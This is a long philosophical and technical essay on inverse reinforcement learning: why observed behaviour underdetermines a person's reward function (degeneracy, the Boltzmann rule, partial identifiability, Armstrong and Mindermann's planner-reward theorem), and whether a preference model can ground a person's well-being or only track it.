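In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell worked out which reward functions would make an observed policy optimal, and there are always many. As The Gradient points out, they include the function that is zero everywhere, since every policy is optimal under it. That function is consistent with Ruth's scales, but it would be equally consistent with her doing nothing.

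Ng and Russell called this problem degeneracy. They suggested choosing the reward function under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by the widest margin, which linear programming can find efficiently. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compare this literature with economists' models of repeated choice and describe the later algorithms as different principles for selecting one reward function from the many that fit. Brian Ziebart and colleagues, for example, objected that real demonstrations are noisy and seldom clearly better than every alternative. Their maximum-entropy method matches the observed averages, such as how much music Ruth plays in a month, and otherwise assumes as little as possible about her behaviour.

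A selection principle produces a definite answer but no evidence that the answer matches Ruth's attitudes. Whether this matters depends on the purpose. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that an engineer who only wants a machine to imitate someone can use an inferred reward function that doesn't correspond to the person's real intentions. But such a function can't be used to find out what the person prefers.

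### The Boltzmann rule

People do not always do the same thing in the same circumstances, so most researchers assume that choices are partly random. According to the commonest assumption, the Boltzmann rule, the probability that a person chooses option c is proportional to the exponential of its utility:

P(c) ∝ exp(βU(c))

The number β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. If β is zero, every option is equally likely, and if β is very large, the person almost always picks the best one. With two options, A and B, the natural logarithm of the odds of choosing A is β(U(A) − U(B)). For decisions with later consequences, researchers replace U with Q.

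Developers of language models use the same formula in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where they train a reward model on people's judgments about which of two replies is better. The reward model scores each reply, and the difference between two scores predicts how often people will prefer one reply to the other. Adding 5 to the score of every reply to a question would therefore not change any prediction.

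### One record of choices, three interpretations

Suppose Omar can either watch a video or call a friend on each of 100 evenings, and he watches a video on 80 of them. The odds of his choosing the video are 4 to 1, so the log-odds are ln 4, or about 1.39. If β is 1 and Omar has no bias, the video is worth 1.39 more to him than the call.

But Omar might be biased toward whatever he can have immediately. The video starts at once, while the friend may take a while to pick up. If this bias adds 2 to the log-odds of choosing the video, the difference in utility must be 1.39 − 2 = −0.61, so the call is worth 0.61 more than the video. Or β might be −1, in which case Omar tends to choose what he values less, and the call is worth 1.39 more.

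| Assumed planner | Inferred preference | Predicted share of videos |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1, no bias | Video worth 1.39 more | 80% |
| β = 1, with 2 added to the log-odds of the immediate option | Call worth 0.61 more | 80% |
| β = −1 | Call worth 1.39 more | 80% |

Watching Omar for another thousand evenings would make the 80% estimate more precise but wouldn't help to choose between the rows. It might help to observe him deciding each morning what to do that evening, when neither option would be immediate. Under the unbiased planner, he would still choose the video 80% of the time, compared with about 35% under the biased planner. But a drop to 35% could also mean that Omar wants different things in the morning and in the evening and makes no mistake at either time.

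Choices of this kind can't rule out the last row of the table, because the rule depends only on β multiplied by U, and reversing the sign of both leaves every prediction the same. Nobody believes that Omar systematically chooses what he values less, but the reason for rejecting that idea has to come from something other than the record of his choices.

Researchers who agree on the numbers can still disagree about what the randomness means. In Rust's own economic models, it represents information that the observer lacks. On this interpretation, Omar chooses what he prefers every evening, and on the 20 evenings when he called, something the observer didn't see, such as the friend's birthday, made the call more attractive. Rawat and Rust explain that in an early Bayesian version of IRL, the randomness represents error, so those 20 calls would be mistakes. Both interpretations use the same formula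 for a single choice and give the same estimate of 1.39.

The two explanations of Omar's choices have different implications for what would benefit him, if we measure benefit by utility. Suppose the call is worth 0 and the video 1.39 on average. If the calls are mistakes, he now gets an average of 0.8 × 1.39 = 1.11 an evening, and software that always started a video would raise this to 1.39. If he has good reasons for the calls, his present average is ln(4 + 1) = 1.61 by the economists' formula, and the same software would lower it to 1.39.

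### Changes in the reward that behaviour cannot reveal

Behaviour does not always fully determine the reward function, even if the planner is known exactly and the data are unlimited. This problem is called partial identifiability. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) works out exactly which changes to a reward function cannot be detected from various kinds of data.

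The simplest such change is to multiply every reward by the same positive number. An optimal policy stays optimal, so an observer cannot infer the scale from it. Under the Boltzmann rule, larger differences in reward make choices more consistent, so an observer who knows β can infer the scale. If β is unknown, the observer cannot, because doubling the rewards and halving β leaves behaviour unchanged.

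Rescaling does not affect which of two evenings is better for Ruth, or whether one improvement is twice as large as another, but it does affect comparisons between her and other people. If Ruth and her sister both want the last concert ticket, we cannot tell who would benefit more from it if we know each woman's rewards only up to scale.

Potential shaping is a less obvious way to change the reward function without changing which actions are best. It assigns a number Φ(s) to each state and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′, where γ is the discount factor. Over a long sequence of states, nearly all of these changes cancel in the discounted total, because the amount added on entering a state is subtracted on leaving it. The total for any future starting in s therefore changes by the same amount, −Φ(s), so the comparison between actions in s is unaffected.

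In the piano example, let Φ be 10 when Ruth is in practice and 0 when she is not. This produces a second reward function:

| Ruth's state | What she does | Original reward | Reward after shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out of practice | Scales | 0 | 9 |
| Out of practice | A piece | 1 | 1 |
| Out of practice | Television | 3 | 3 |
| In practice | Scales | 0 | −1 |
| In practice | A piece | 10 | 0 |
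| In practice | Television | 3 | −7 |

Both functions lead Ruth to alternate scales and pieces. They also lead to the same behaviour if she follows the Boltzmann rule. But if we took the rewards to measure what is good for her in itself, the original function would imply that playing pieces well is good for her and that scales are only a means to it. The shaped function would imply that her best evenings are those she spends on scales and that playing a piece well is worth nothing. The data therefore leave open which activities are ends and which are only means, a distinction that a theory of well-being needs.

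Adding the same number to every reward is also a form of potential shaping when the process has no end. If we subtracted 100 from every reward in the table, Ruth would behave the same way. Her behaviour shows which evenings are better than others, but not whether any are good for her.

The remaining important change is redistribution over successor states, which moves reward between an action's possible outcomes without changing the action's average reward. Suppose Ruth's sister answers half the time when Ruth rings. One reward function gives 10 if she answers and 0 if the call goes to voicemail, and another reverses these values. Ringing has an average reward of 5 under both, so Ruth would ring equally often. But Ruth benefits from talking to her sister only under the first function.

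Skalse and colleagues prove that different data leave different changes undetected:

| What the researcher observes | Changes to the reward that remain undetected |
|---|---|
| The full policy of a person who acts optimally | Rescaling, potential shaping, redistribution, and any other change that leaves the same actions optimal |
| The full policy of a person who follows the Boltzmann rule with known β | Potential shaping and redistribution |
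| Boltzmann comparisons, with known β, between complete histories | Potential shaping that shifts all starting states equally, and changes to rewards that the person can never reach |
| Boltzmann comparisons, with known β, between any two possible stretches of behaviour | Only changes to the rewards for impossible transitions |

Comparisons between stretches of behaviour reveal so much because the researcher can ask about one evening apart from what follows it. If Ruth says that an evening of playing a piece well is better than an evening of scales, her answer rules out the shaped function. The result requires unlimited data and noise of exactly the Boltzmann form. It also allows comparisons with an empty stretch, in which nothing happens. In theory, these comparisons fix the zero point, but it is not obvious how Ruth would decide whether an evening of television was better than no evening.

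Noisy comparisons reveal more than perfect ones. If Ruth always picked the better of two evenings, her choices would show only how she ranks them. Under the Boltzmann rule, she makes more mistakes when the evenings are close in value, so how often she makes them shows how far apart the evenings are. This inference works only if the assumed kind of noise is right.

### When circumstances change

If software only has to choose good actions for Ruth in her present circumstances, much of this ambiguity is harmless, because the same actions are best under all the remaining reward functions. It becomes harmful when circumstances change. Suppose that Ruth's sister gets a better phone and now answers nine calls in ten. Ringing is now worth 9 under the function that rewards conversation, but only 1 under the function that rewards voicemail, which is less than the 3 she gets from television. Skalse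 and colleagues prove more generally that when rewards can depend on what an action leads to, a function that fits the old circumstances can imply almost anything about actions whose consequences have changed.

Good predictions are therefore not enough to identify a person's reward function. Rawat and Rust describe a trivial method that fits any behaviour perfectly by setting the reward of each action to the logarithm of how often the person chooses it. For Omar, the video gets ln 0.8 = −0.22 and the call gets ln 0.2 = −1.61. In a case like Ruth's, this method counts the later benefits of playing scales as if they were part of the reward for playing them, so its predictions may fail once scales no longer lead to the same results.

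Economists often want to predict what would happen in new circumstances and judge who would be better off. Rawat and Rust describe a study that estimated Danish drivers' preferences under very high taxes on new cars, and concluded that lowering the tax on new cars and raising the tax on petrol would improve the welfare of most citizens. A good fit to existing behaviour is not enough to support such a conclusion. Some predictions about new circumstances are the same for every reward function that fits the data, but others depend on which function the economist selects.

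Observing the person in different circumstances can narrow the range of possible reward functions. Haoyang Cao and colleagues showed in 2021 that behaviour in two environments with sufficiently different transition probabilities can identify the rewards up to a constant, if the planner is known. An observer might also watch Ruth during a period when the effects of practice last for a week.

Another way is to assume that some rewards are already known. Ruth's example has six rewards, but her policy contains only four independent probabilities, two for each state. If we knew that television was worth 3 to her in both states, we could recover the other four rewards and rule out the shaped function. Economists call such a known option an anchor. A 2026 study of people who read serialised fiction online used stopping as the anchor and set its value to zero.

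Rawat and Rust call assumptions like setting the value of one action to zero "far from innocuous", because if that value is wrong, the inferred rewards are wrong too, even though the model still fits the behaviour perfectly. Stopping after a chapter might be pleasant for a reader with friends waiting downstairs and miserable for one who dreads the silence. If the model sets the value of stopping to zero for both, it can attribute a difference in how pleasant stopping is to a difference in how much they like the book.

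Beliefs add further uncertainty. Economists often assume that people's expectations match the real probabilities, but Tony's mistake about the closed restaurant shows that they may not. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) extends the problem to an agent's whole model of the world, which behaviour also leaves partly undetermined. Researchers can sometimes avoid this uncertainty by studying cases where the reward is clear. One study assumed that professional tennis players want to win the game, and used their serves to infer their beliefs about where to aim. We can't assume as safely that we know what Ruth is trying to achieve after dinner.

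### When the planner is unknown too

All of these results take the planner as given. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an observer can learn from behaviour if the observer must also infer the planner. They define a planner p as a function that turns any reward function R into a policy. They model a person as a planner-reward pair (p, R), which fits the person's policy π if p(R) = π. They assume the observer already knows π perfectly, including what the person would do in situations that never arise, so further observation cannot help.

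Their first theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. To prove this, they let the planner ignore the reward function and always produce that policy. So behaviour alone does not exclude any reward function. Omar may want above all to stand in cold rain, but have a planner that makes him watch videos regardless.

That planner is absurd, and the theorem would matter little if there were an easy way to exclude absurd planners. To show why this is difficult, Armstrong and Mindermann construct three pairs that fit any policy:

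- an indifferent planner, which produces the policy whatever the reward, together with a reward of zero for everything;
- a greedy planner, which takes the action with the highest immediate reward, together with a reward of 1 for whatever the person in fact does and 0 for anything else;
- an anti-greedy planner, which takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, together with the negative of that reward function.

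The indifferent pair implies that Omar wants nothing. The greedy pair implies that he wants exactly what he does and never makes a mistake, and the anti-greedy pair implies that everything he does is a mistake.

A system that doesn't know which reward function is right also cannot rule out high regret by choosing a cautious policy. Regret is how much less reward the chosen policy gets than the best policy would. Armstrong and Mindermann use a result that Tom Everitt and colleagues published in 2017 to show that every policy has some reward function on which its regret is at least half the largest regret possible for any policy and any reward function.

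The reason is that every reward function has an opposite. Let R be the reward function under which the largest possible regret, M, occurs. The best and worst policies under R differ by M. A policy in the lower half of that range has a regret of at least M/2 under R, and a policy in the upper half has a regret of at least M/2 under −R, because reversing the rewards makes the worst policy the best. For example, suppose the video is worth 1 to Omar and the call −1, or the other way round. A system that tosses a coin every evening earns 0 on average, which is 1 less than the best policy earns and half the maximum loss of 2.

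### Why simplicity does not help

Scientists face a similar problem when many theories fit their data, and they often prefer the simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. They show that the three degenerate pairs are among the simplest that fit the behaviour.

If a planner and a reward function fit a policy, applying the planner to the reward produces that policy, so the pair cannot be much simpler than the policy. The degenerate pairs add only a few instructions to the policy, such as "ignore the reward" or "give 1 for doing this", so they are close to the minimum complexity.

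Simplicity also fails to distinguish a reward function from its opposite. For any planner and reward function that together fit the behaviour, one can reverse the sign of the reward and have the planner reverse it back before using it. The new pair needs only a few more instructions, so it is about as simple as the original, but it implies that the person wants the opposite. The row with β = −1 in Omar's table is an example.

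These results assume a "reasonable" programming language, in which a few simple operations have short code. Someone could invent a language that encodes the correct description of human preferences in one character, but they would already need to know that description. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't help, and neither does requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex. That requirement would exclude the three degenerate pairs, but other degenerate pairs could spread the complexity more evenly.

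Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but do not prove, that any pair of planner and reward function we would find sensible is considerably more complex than the degenerate ones. In one experiment, how much people would pay for goods changed after they thought about the last digits of their social security numbers, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A complete planner would have to specify the size of this bias and of hundreds of others. People also disagree about what is rational. When Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky studied the Allais paradox in 1974, some participants changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other answer. If no single standard of rationality is implicit in behaviour, describing one takes additional information.

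The conjecture is plausible, but the problem does not depend on it. Even if a sensible pair were the simplest, a pair with the opposite reward function would be almost as simple. Simplicity would still give little reason to be confident that Omar wanted what he seemed to want.

### Normative assumptions

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about the planner or the reward, which cannot be deduced from observations. They point out that people constantly judge what others want and when others are being irrational, and that people often agree in these judgments. Since the theorem applies to human observers too, people must share assumptions beyond simplicity.

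They compare their result with David Hume's argument that one cannot derive an "ought" from an "is" without further assumptions, treating behaviour as the "is" and the person's reward function as the "ought".

The comparison conflates two questions. The first is whether Omar finds calling his friend more appealing than watching a video, which is a factual question about his mind. If his behaviour doesn't settle it, the difficulty is like that of telling what Tony believed about the restaurant, and evidence about Omar's thoughts and feelings might settle it. Whether Omar *ought* to call his friend, or would be better off if he did, is a further question, and Hume's argument applies to that one.

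The comparison fits the planner better. Calling some of Omar's choices mistakes requires a standard for choosing well. That standard might be Omar's own, in which case it is again a psychological fact to discover. But if an engineer decides that choices made late at night count for less, the standard is the engineer's, and data about Omar's evenings cannot confirm it. "Normative assumption" therefore covers both empirical assumptions that are hard to test and judgments about how people should choose.

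### When the assumed planner is wrong

In practice, researchers assume a particular planner, a model of how preferences lead to behaviour. The planner will always be somewhat wrong, since a complete account would, as Skalse and Abate observe, answer many of the main questions of psychology. Researchers call this error misspecification, and it doesn't necessarily cause a visible failure. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out that an algorithm that assumes the wrong planner still yields a well-defined reward function, which need not be the person's own.

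Skalse and Abate find that reward inference with the standard planners tolerates some errors in the planner but is very sensitive to others. Even a small error about the discount factor or the transition probabilities can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward.

This can happen with discounting. Suppose Ruth is just willing to give up an evening of television, worth 3, for a concert 100 evenings later. If γ is 0.99, the concert must be worth 3 / 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 8. If γ is 0.95, it must be worth about 507. So an observer who is wrong by 0.04 about γ could misjudge how much Ruth wants to hear the concert by a factor of about 60.

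Skalse and Abate cite work by Rachel Freedman and colleagues which found that mistakes about what a person could have chosen are sometimes catastrophic for inferring their preferences. If Ruth's log lists the piano as available on a night when the tuner had taken it apart, she will seem to have preferred television to music.

Reward functions can still be useful for prediction. Rawat and Rust report that researchers fitted one with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips recorded by Google Maps, and that the resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16–24%. Treating drivers' choices as nearly optimal is probably not far wrong when they mostly want to arrive soon and safely. Omar's evenings are different because the dispute is about whether he prefers what he usually chooses.

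### Replies that improve the planner

One reply is to build known human biases into the planner. Most IRL algorithms assume people discount the future exponentially, with a discount factor γ. Psychologists have found that hyperbolic discounting often fits people's choices better. In a common version, a reward r that arrives after d days has a present value of r / (1 + kd). If k is 1, a reward of 10 today is worth 10, while a reward of 15 tomorrow is worth 7.5. But a week earlier, the 10 is worth 1.25 and the 15 is worth 1.67. Someone who discounts this way will plan to wait for the 15, then take the 10 when the day comes.

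Owain Evans and colleagues developed methods that infer such biases and the person's preferences together. Their work matters because, as Armstrong and Mindermann note, repeating the same biased choice misleads an algorithm that expects only random errors. Ordinary IRL would treat Omar's eightieth video as more evidence that he prefers videos. In an empirical study that Skalse and Abate cite, Lawrence Chan and colleagues found that misspecified planners led to large errors in the inferred reward, and that these errors shrank as the planners became more accurate.

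Experiments on discounting add evidence, since they show that people's choices reverse predictably. But attributing the reversal to the planner means counting the impatient choice as a mistake. Someone could instead attribute it to the reward function and say that people care more about what is about to happen. The experiments fit both descriptions. Researchers who choose the first usually rely on people's regrets, which are further evidence, or on the judgment that a rational person would not discount this way.

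Another reply is to learn the planner from data. This requires tasks where the researcher already knows what people want. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) proposes collecting behaviour on such tasks and training a model to infer reward directly from behaviour. If people who are trying to win a game keep making the same wrong move, the model can learn to discount that move as evidence of what they want. Rohin Shah and colleagues had earlier tried learning the planner and the reward in separate steps and, according to Skalse and Abate, found significant practical difficulties.

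The behaviour on these tasks is new evidence about how people err. Applying it to Ruth or Omar requires assuming that people err in similar ways when they choose how to spend an evening. This empirical assumption is hard to check without already knowing what people want from their evenings. The labels on the training tasks may also contain judgments. Whether someone won a game is easy to label, but labelling an evening with friends as more rewarding than an evening of television puts a view about good evenings into the data.

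Models of bounded rationality instead treat apparent mistakes as sensible uses of limited time and attention. Skalse and Abate give the example of a traveller who takes a direct train although a route with several changes would be slightly faster if she caught every connection. Her choice is reasonable if she knows that she sometimes misses trains. Economists have also shown that the Boltzmann rule can result when a person decides optimally how much information to gather before choosing, given that gathering it takes effort. On that account, Omar occasionally departs from his usual choice because thinking harder is not worth the effort.

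Measurements of memory and attention can support such a model, but they do not show how to treat effort when judging what is good for someone. If Ruth watches the series because walking to the piano feels like too much trouble, a modeller could subtract the trouble from the value of playing, which would make her choice optimal. Another modeller could treat the trouble as an obstacle to what she really wants. Some researchers hope to avoid such modelling choices by asking which behaviour would have been optimal in the environment where humans evolved. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that this would be extremely difficult, and that it wrongly assumes human goals are roughly the same as evolution's.

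### Evidence other than choices

Observers can also ask people what they want. Skalse and colleagues prove that combining two sources of data reduces the ambiguity if each is affected by some change in the reward that does not affect the other. Observing Ruth's evenings does not show whether she plays scales for their own sake, but asking her might.

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem may seem to defeat this reply as well. Talking is behaviour, so we could include everything Omar would say in his policy, and for any reward function, some planner would still produce that policy from it. He might say "I wish I had called" because his planner makes him say it, regardless of what he wants. To learn from his words, we have to assume he usually means them.

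This assumption is that certain words usually go with certain states of mind. Unlike the decision to discount late-night choices, it does not specify how Omar should choose. People's reports are imperfect evidence. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a finding that the order of survey questions can change how people describe their own values. But an observer can vary the order, ask on different days, and compare the answers with signs of pleasure or disappointment.

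They also consider how a decision is made. Alice is playing poker with Bob and has a hand that only one unlikely hand could beat. Bob has been playing very confidently. Alice calls. She may want to win money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and think, based on his confidence, that she will probably lose. These two reward functions are exact opposites, yet both explain the call. If Alice were a computer program, we could read the code to see whether it estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner, and whether it called when it expected to win or to lose.

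Even then, we would need to know that the part of the program labelled "chance of winning" really represented her chance of winning. For a human Alice, researchers would have to work out what states of her brain represent, which is much harder than reading labels. But such evidence would bear directly on what she wanted when she called, and we could use it without deciding whether calling was a mistake.

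## Whether a preference model can ground a person's good or only track it

If a researcher learned from Alice's brain that she wanted to win when she called, she would still have wanted to win had nobody looked. The same seems true of whatever researchers infer from behaviour. A simple argument makes the point general:

1. If subjectivism is true, a person's attitudes ground what is good for that person.
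2. A representation of an attitude is not that attitude.
3. A preference model is a representation of a person's attitudes, inferred from the effects of those attitudes.
4. So a preference model does not ground what is good for a person. At most, it tracks it.

The conclusion does not quite follow, because someone could accept all three premises and still think that the model helps to ground Ruth's attitudes, which then ground what is good for her. Grounding usually passes along such chains. If standing at the gate with placards makes the truck drivers picketers, and picketing makes them strikers, then standing there with placards helps to make them strikers. The argument therefore also needs the premise that a model of someone's attitudes does not ground those attitudes.

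Things other than a person's attitudes can also help make something good for her. When Ruth's sister calls, her sister's jokes help make the call good for Ruth as part of what she likes, although they are not Ruth's attitudes. A preference model could do the same for someone who wanted something that involved the model.

### The premises

Subjectivism is the view that attitudes ground what is good for a person. Objectivists can therefore accept that if subjectivism is true, attitudes ground a person's good, while denying that subjectivism is true.

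A representation of an attitude is usually not the attitude itself, just as a map of Paris is not Paris. But some things represent themselves. The sentence "This sentence is short" is about itself, and perhaps a desire can be partly about itself too. Ruth's fondness for a crime series and the file that represents it on a company's server, however, are plainly two things. They have different locations and histories, and either can exist without the other.

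The description of preference models is roughly right. Some software also predicts what Ruth will like from the choices of similar viewers, so part of its evidence comes from other people's attitudes. Economists who define preference as a pattern of choice would say their models describe the pattern and not an attitude behind it. On that definition, the model is even further from being the attitude.

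It matters that the inference runs from effects to causes because, as Putnam (1965) argues in *Brains and Behavior*, "causes are not logical constructions out of their effects". After scientists discovered the polio virus, doctors said that some patients with all the symptoms had never had polio. Putnam concludes that "polio" had always meant the disease that normally causes those symptoms, not the symptoms themselves. He thinks pain is related to wincing in the same way. If wanting is also related to choosing in this way, then a model built from Ruth's choices is like a diagnosis based on symptoms, which a doctor can get wrong without changing which disease the patient has.

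### Changing one thing at a time

We can test what grounds Ruth's good by changing her attitudes, her behaviour or the model while keeping the others the same.

| What changes | What stays the same | What a subjectivist would say |
|---|---|---|
| The piano lid jams, so she watches television instead | She still loves playing, and television leaves her cold | Playing is still what would be good for her, and she is missing it |
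| Her love of the crime series fades, and she now uses it to drown out the neighbours | She puts it on just as often | The series is no longer good in itself for her |
| A software bug moves the news to the top of her ranking | Her attitudes and her behaviour | The news has not become good for her |
| The company deletes the model | Her attitudes and her behaviour | Nothing has changed |

Behaviour can also change without an obvious obstacle like a jammed lid. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) describes someone who wants Cecilia, a child, to do well. The person may be less disposed to help her when sleepy or in low spirits, but does not seem to care about her any less.

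Ruth's good could survive the model's deletion even if the model had helped to ground it. Picketing was part of the truck drivers' strike, but the drivers could have stayed on strike without it. Someone could similarly claim that the model helps to ground Ruth's good while it exists, and that her attitudes ground it alone once the model is gone. The software bug is a better test of this claim, because the model then exists and ranks the news first, but Ruth doesn't like the news and gets nothing out of it. If the model adds nothing to her good when it is present, and removing it takes nothing away, it plays no part in grounding her good. People also had good and bad evenings long before preference models existed.

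A defender could answer that Ruth's ranking would still exist if a company deleted the file storing it, because the ranking is a function, an abstract object like the number seven, and existed before anyone computed it. But every other ranking of her evenings exists in the same sense, including the one with the news at the top. Something has to make one of these rankings hers, and subjectivists will say that her attitudes do.

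### Pain without pain behaviour, and hope without action

Putnam argued against logical behaviourism, which in its weaker form holds that statements about the mind entail statements about behaviour. He imagined a community of "super-spartans" who feel pain and dislike it as much as we do, but who for ideological reasons have trained themselves never to wince, groan or sweat, and who mention their pain only in pleasant voices. After a very long time, their society becomes what he calls the X-world, where nobody mentions pain at all and everyone pretends not to know the word. An X-worlder might think that he will scream if the pain lasts another minute, and that screaming would disgrace his family, but no one around him would notice anything.

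X-worlders might still avoid hot stoves, and an engineer could infer a preference from that. But we can imagine that they hide this preference too. A model fitted to their choices would then rank touching a hot stove the same as touching a cold one. Anyone who thinks the burn is bad for X-worlders has to explain why by something other than their behaviour.

Putnam thought there could still be evidence of such pain. Scientists might discover waves from human brains that they could decode into a person's unspoken thoughts. If the X-worlders' waves decoded into coherent complaints about pain, the best explanation would be that they were in pain, though scientists would have to reconsider if they found other waves that decoded into boasts about having fooled everyone. So researchers could discover what the X-worlders feel, but not from their overt behaviour.

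In *Why I Evince No Worry about Super-Spartans*, Schwitzgebel (2017) argues that the example does not refute views that identify attitudes with dispositions. Sugar is soluble because it tends to dissolve in water under normal conditions. On an imaginary planet called PureWater, people protect the only patch of water with membranes that seal any object as soon as it enters. Sugar never dissolves there, but it is still soluble. An X-worlder may likewise be disposed to scream, although his wish to hide his pain always prevents him. Schwitzgebel's own dispositional theory covers belief and other attitudes but not pain, and the dispositions it counts include dispositions to have conscious experiences, such as inner speech. In *Spartans, Strawmen, and Symptoms*, Hocutt makes the related point that behaviourists have typically claimed only that a difference in state of mind makes a discoverable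 difference to how a person is disposed to behave.

These replies defend dispositions rather than records of behaviour. An engineer on PureWater who relied on what happens to sugar there would classify it as insoluble, and would need to know which conditions are normal to do better. When a reader asked Schwitzgebel how to tell an abnormal case from a counterexample, he called the question tricky and favoured a pragmatic answer, on which theorists may set some cases aside if the resulting description is useful for their purposes. That may be acceptable in a theory of belief, but it would be awkward in a theory of well-being, because what is good for Ruth should not depend on whether a company finds it useful to set her tired evenings aside. A subjectivist who identifies attitudes with dispositions needs facts about Ruth that settle which conditions count.

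Galen Strawson imagines weather watchers, intelligent beings rooted to the ground who have thoughts, emotions and a deep interest in the local weather. Nothing in their make-up allows them to behave in any way, so they seem to lack even blocked dispositions to act, but they can still hope for sun. Strawson concludes that desire is more closely connected to pleasure and displeasure than to action. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, actual people who have lost their dispositions to act through neurological injury might be another example.

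Milligan (2007), in *Whimsical Desires*, rejects the obvious reply that the weather watchers would try to bring about sunshine if they could, and so are disposed to act after all. He objects that this makes it too easy to have a disposition. Following Strawson, he excludes conditions that would turn something into an agent. Otherwise, a pile of the chemicals in Milligan's body would be disposed to applaud at the end of *Tristan and Isolde*, since it would applaud if someone arranged it correctly.

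Milligan's own example is an ordinary man whose close friend has written a paper arguing that a strange substance on a distant planet is water. The man wants his friend to be right, so once he understands the paper, he wants the substance to be water. He knows nothing he does could affect this, and he may be too calm to pace about or gaze at the sky. Perhaps he would act if he believed he could help, but Milligan thinks counting this as a present disposition also stretches the notion too far.

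Philosophers who define desire by action can answer that the weather watchers have only wishes. Roughley, in *Wanting and Affect*, thinks that the weather watchers do refute the view that wanting is a disposition to act, but he questions Strawson's support for his positive account. For a subjectivist, the label matters less than whether a sunny morning is good for a weather watcher who hoped for it and delights in it. If it is, then an attitude can ground a good for a being that has no behaviour to model. That would show that well-being does not require a preference model, but it would leave open whether a model could help to ground the good of people who do act.

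### If wanting is a disposition to act

Lauria and Deonna write in their introduction to *The Nature of Desire* (2017) that most philosophers since Hume have assumed that desire is essentially a motivational state, though few have defended this in detail. They also describe a rival tradition, going back at least to Aristotle, which treats desiring something as evaluating it positively. On a common version of the motivational view, a person who desires something is disposed to do whatever they believe is likely to bring it about. Alvarez reports in *Desires, Dispositions and the Explanation of Action* that philosophers also commonly regard desires as causes of the actions that manifest them.

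If this view is correct, Ruth's disposition to put on the series is her desire for it, and that desire grounds what is good for her. There would then be no further feeling behind her choices that a model might miss, and a complete description of her dispositions would completely describe what grounds her good.

Ruth's behaviour would also be better evidence of what is good for her. But a model of her preferences only describes her dispositions, just as a chemist's table describes the solubility of sugar. A misprint in the table would not change whether sugar dissolves, and an error in the model would not change Ruth's dispositions or what is good for her.

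Another problem with the view, as Heathwood's examples showed, is that it counts the urge to turn on radios as a desire. Dennis Stampe gave the further example of a nervous tennis player who believes that a certain serve will be a double fault, and who may become disposed to serve that way because she believes it. By the definition above, she would desire to double-fault.

Functionalists require more of a desire. In David Lewis's 1972 version, a desire is an internal state that plays enough of the causal roles we associate with desire. These might include leading a person to act, to feel pleasure at the prospect of what is desired, and to notice information about it. Functionalists usually allow that states made of different materials can play the same role. Putnam, who sketches such a view in a note to his paper, says that designers could build a given preference function into many different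 physical systems. So perhaps a preference model could be a desire.

Whether a state of the model could be one of Ruth's desires depends on where the model runs. If a program on a company's server simulated her in such detail that it had desires, they would be the program's own, and satisfying them would at most be good for the program. But if the model ran on a chip in Ruth's brain and made her long for the piano, look forward to playing and sit down to practise, a functionalist could say that its state was one of her desires. Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued in 1998 that a notebook can hold some of a man's beliefs if he has lost his memory and relies on the notebook as other people rely on memory. By similar reasoning, an external device could perhaps hold some of Ruth's preferences.

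In these cases the device would ground something because of its role in Ruth's life, regardless of how accurately it modelled her. Even a perfectly accurate ranking would not be one of her desires if it only sat on a server, but a ranking that was wildly wrong about her when surgeons implanted it might become one.

Timothy Schroeder's theory of desire comes closest to the vocabulary of AI researchers. On his view, to desire something is to use representations of it to drive reward-based learning, which in humans is made possible by the brain's dopamine-releasing system. If he is right, IRL might be a fairly literal attempt to find out what Ruth desires. But the desire would be in her own learning system, and the engineer's reward function would be a hypothesis about it.

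### If the best interpretation fixes what a person wants

Interpretivists use something like a model to explain what wanting is, holding that a person wants something if the best interpretation of their behaviour attributes that want to them. Donald Davidson developed the idea by imagining someone who has to work out a stranger's language and beliefs from what the stranger says and does in various circumstances. *Davidson's Philosophy of Language of the Field Linguist* quotes his claim that what a fully informed interpreter could learn about a speaker's meaning "is all there is to learn", and he said the same of beliefs. Lewis had his own version of this exercise. Daniel Dennett proposed the "intentional stance", in which we predict what something will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires.

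If this is true of desires, then a perfect model of Ruth's preferences would contain the interpretation that makes it true that she wants what she wants, rather than a guess about something behind her behaviour. A subjectivist would then have to include the model in the explanation of what is good for her.

Interpretivists hold that people want what an interpreter with all the relevant facts and the right principles would say they want. These principles include charity, which favours interpretations on which a person is mostly reasonable. An actual interpreter's opinion doesn't determine what someone wants. If it did, Ruth's desires would change whenever an engineer had a new idea about them. Lewis said explicitly that he was asking how the facts about a person determine what the person believes and desires, not how anyone could find out.

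In Frugé's example, a building's height makes it illegal under a town's law. For an interpretivist, Ruth's behaviour and circumstances are like the height, and the principles of interpretation are like the law. The company's model is like a surveyor's report that the building is illegal, which does not make the building illegal even if the report is flawless.

An interpretivist could still insist that the best interpretation is itself a ranking, and that Ruth's preferring the piano consists in the piano's place in that ranking. If the company's model contains the same ranking, then in one sense it is the best interpretation, just as two copies of a score contain the same symphony. Subjectivists who accept this version of interpretivism must concede that a ranking with exactly the model's content helps to explain what is good for Ruth. But computing the ranking did not make it the best interpretation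 of her. It would still be the best if every copy were lost, because her behaviour and the principles of interpretation would be the same.

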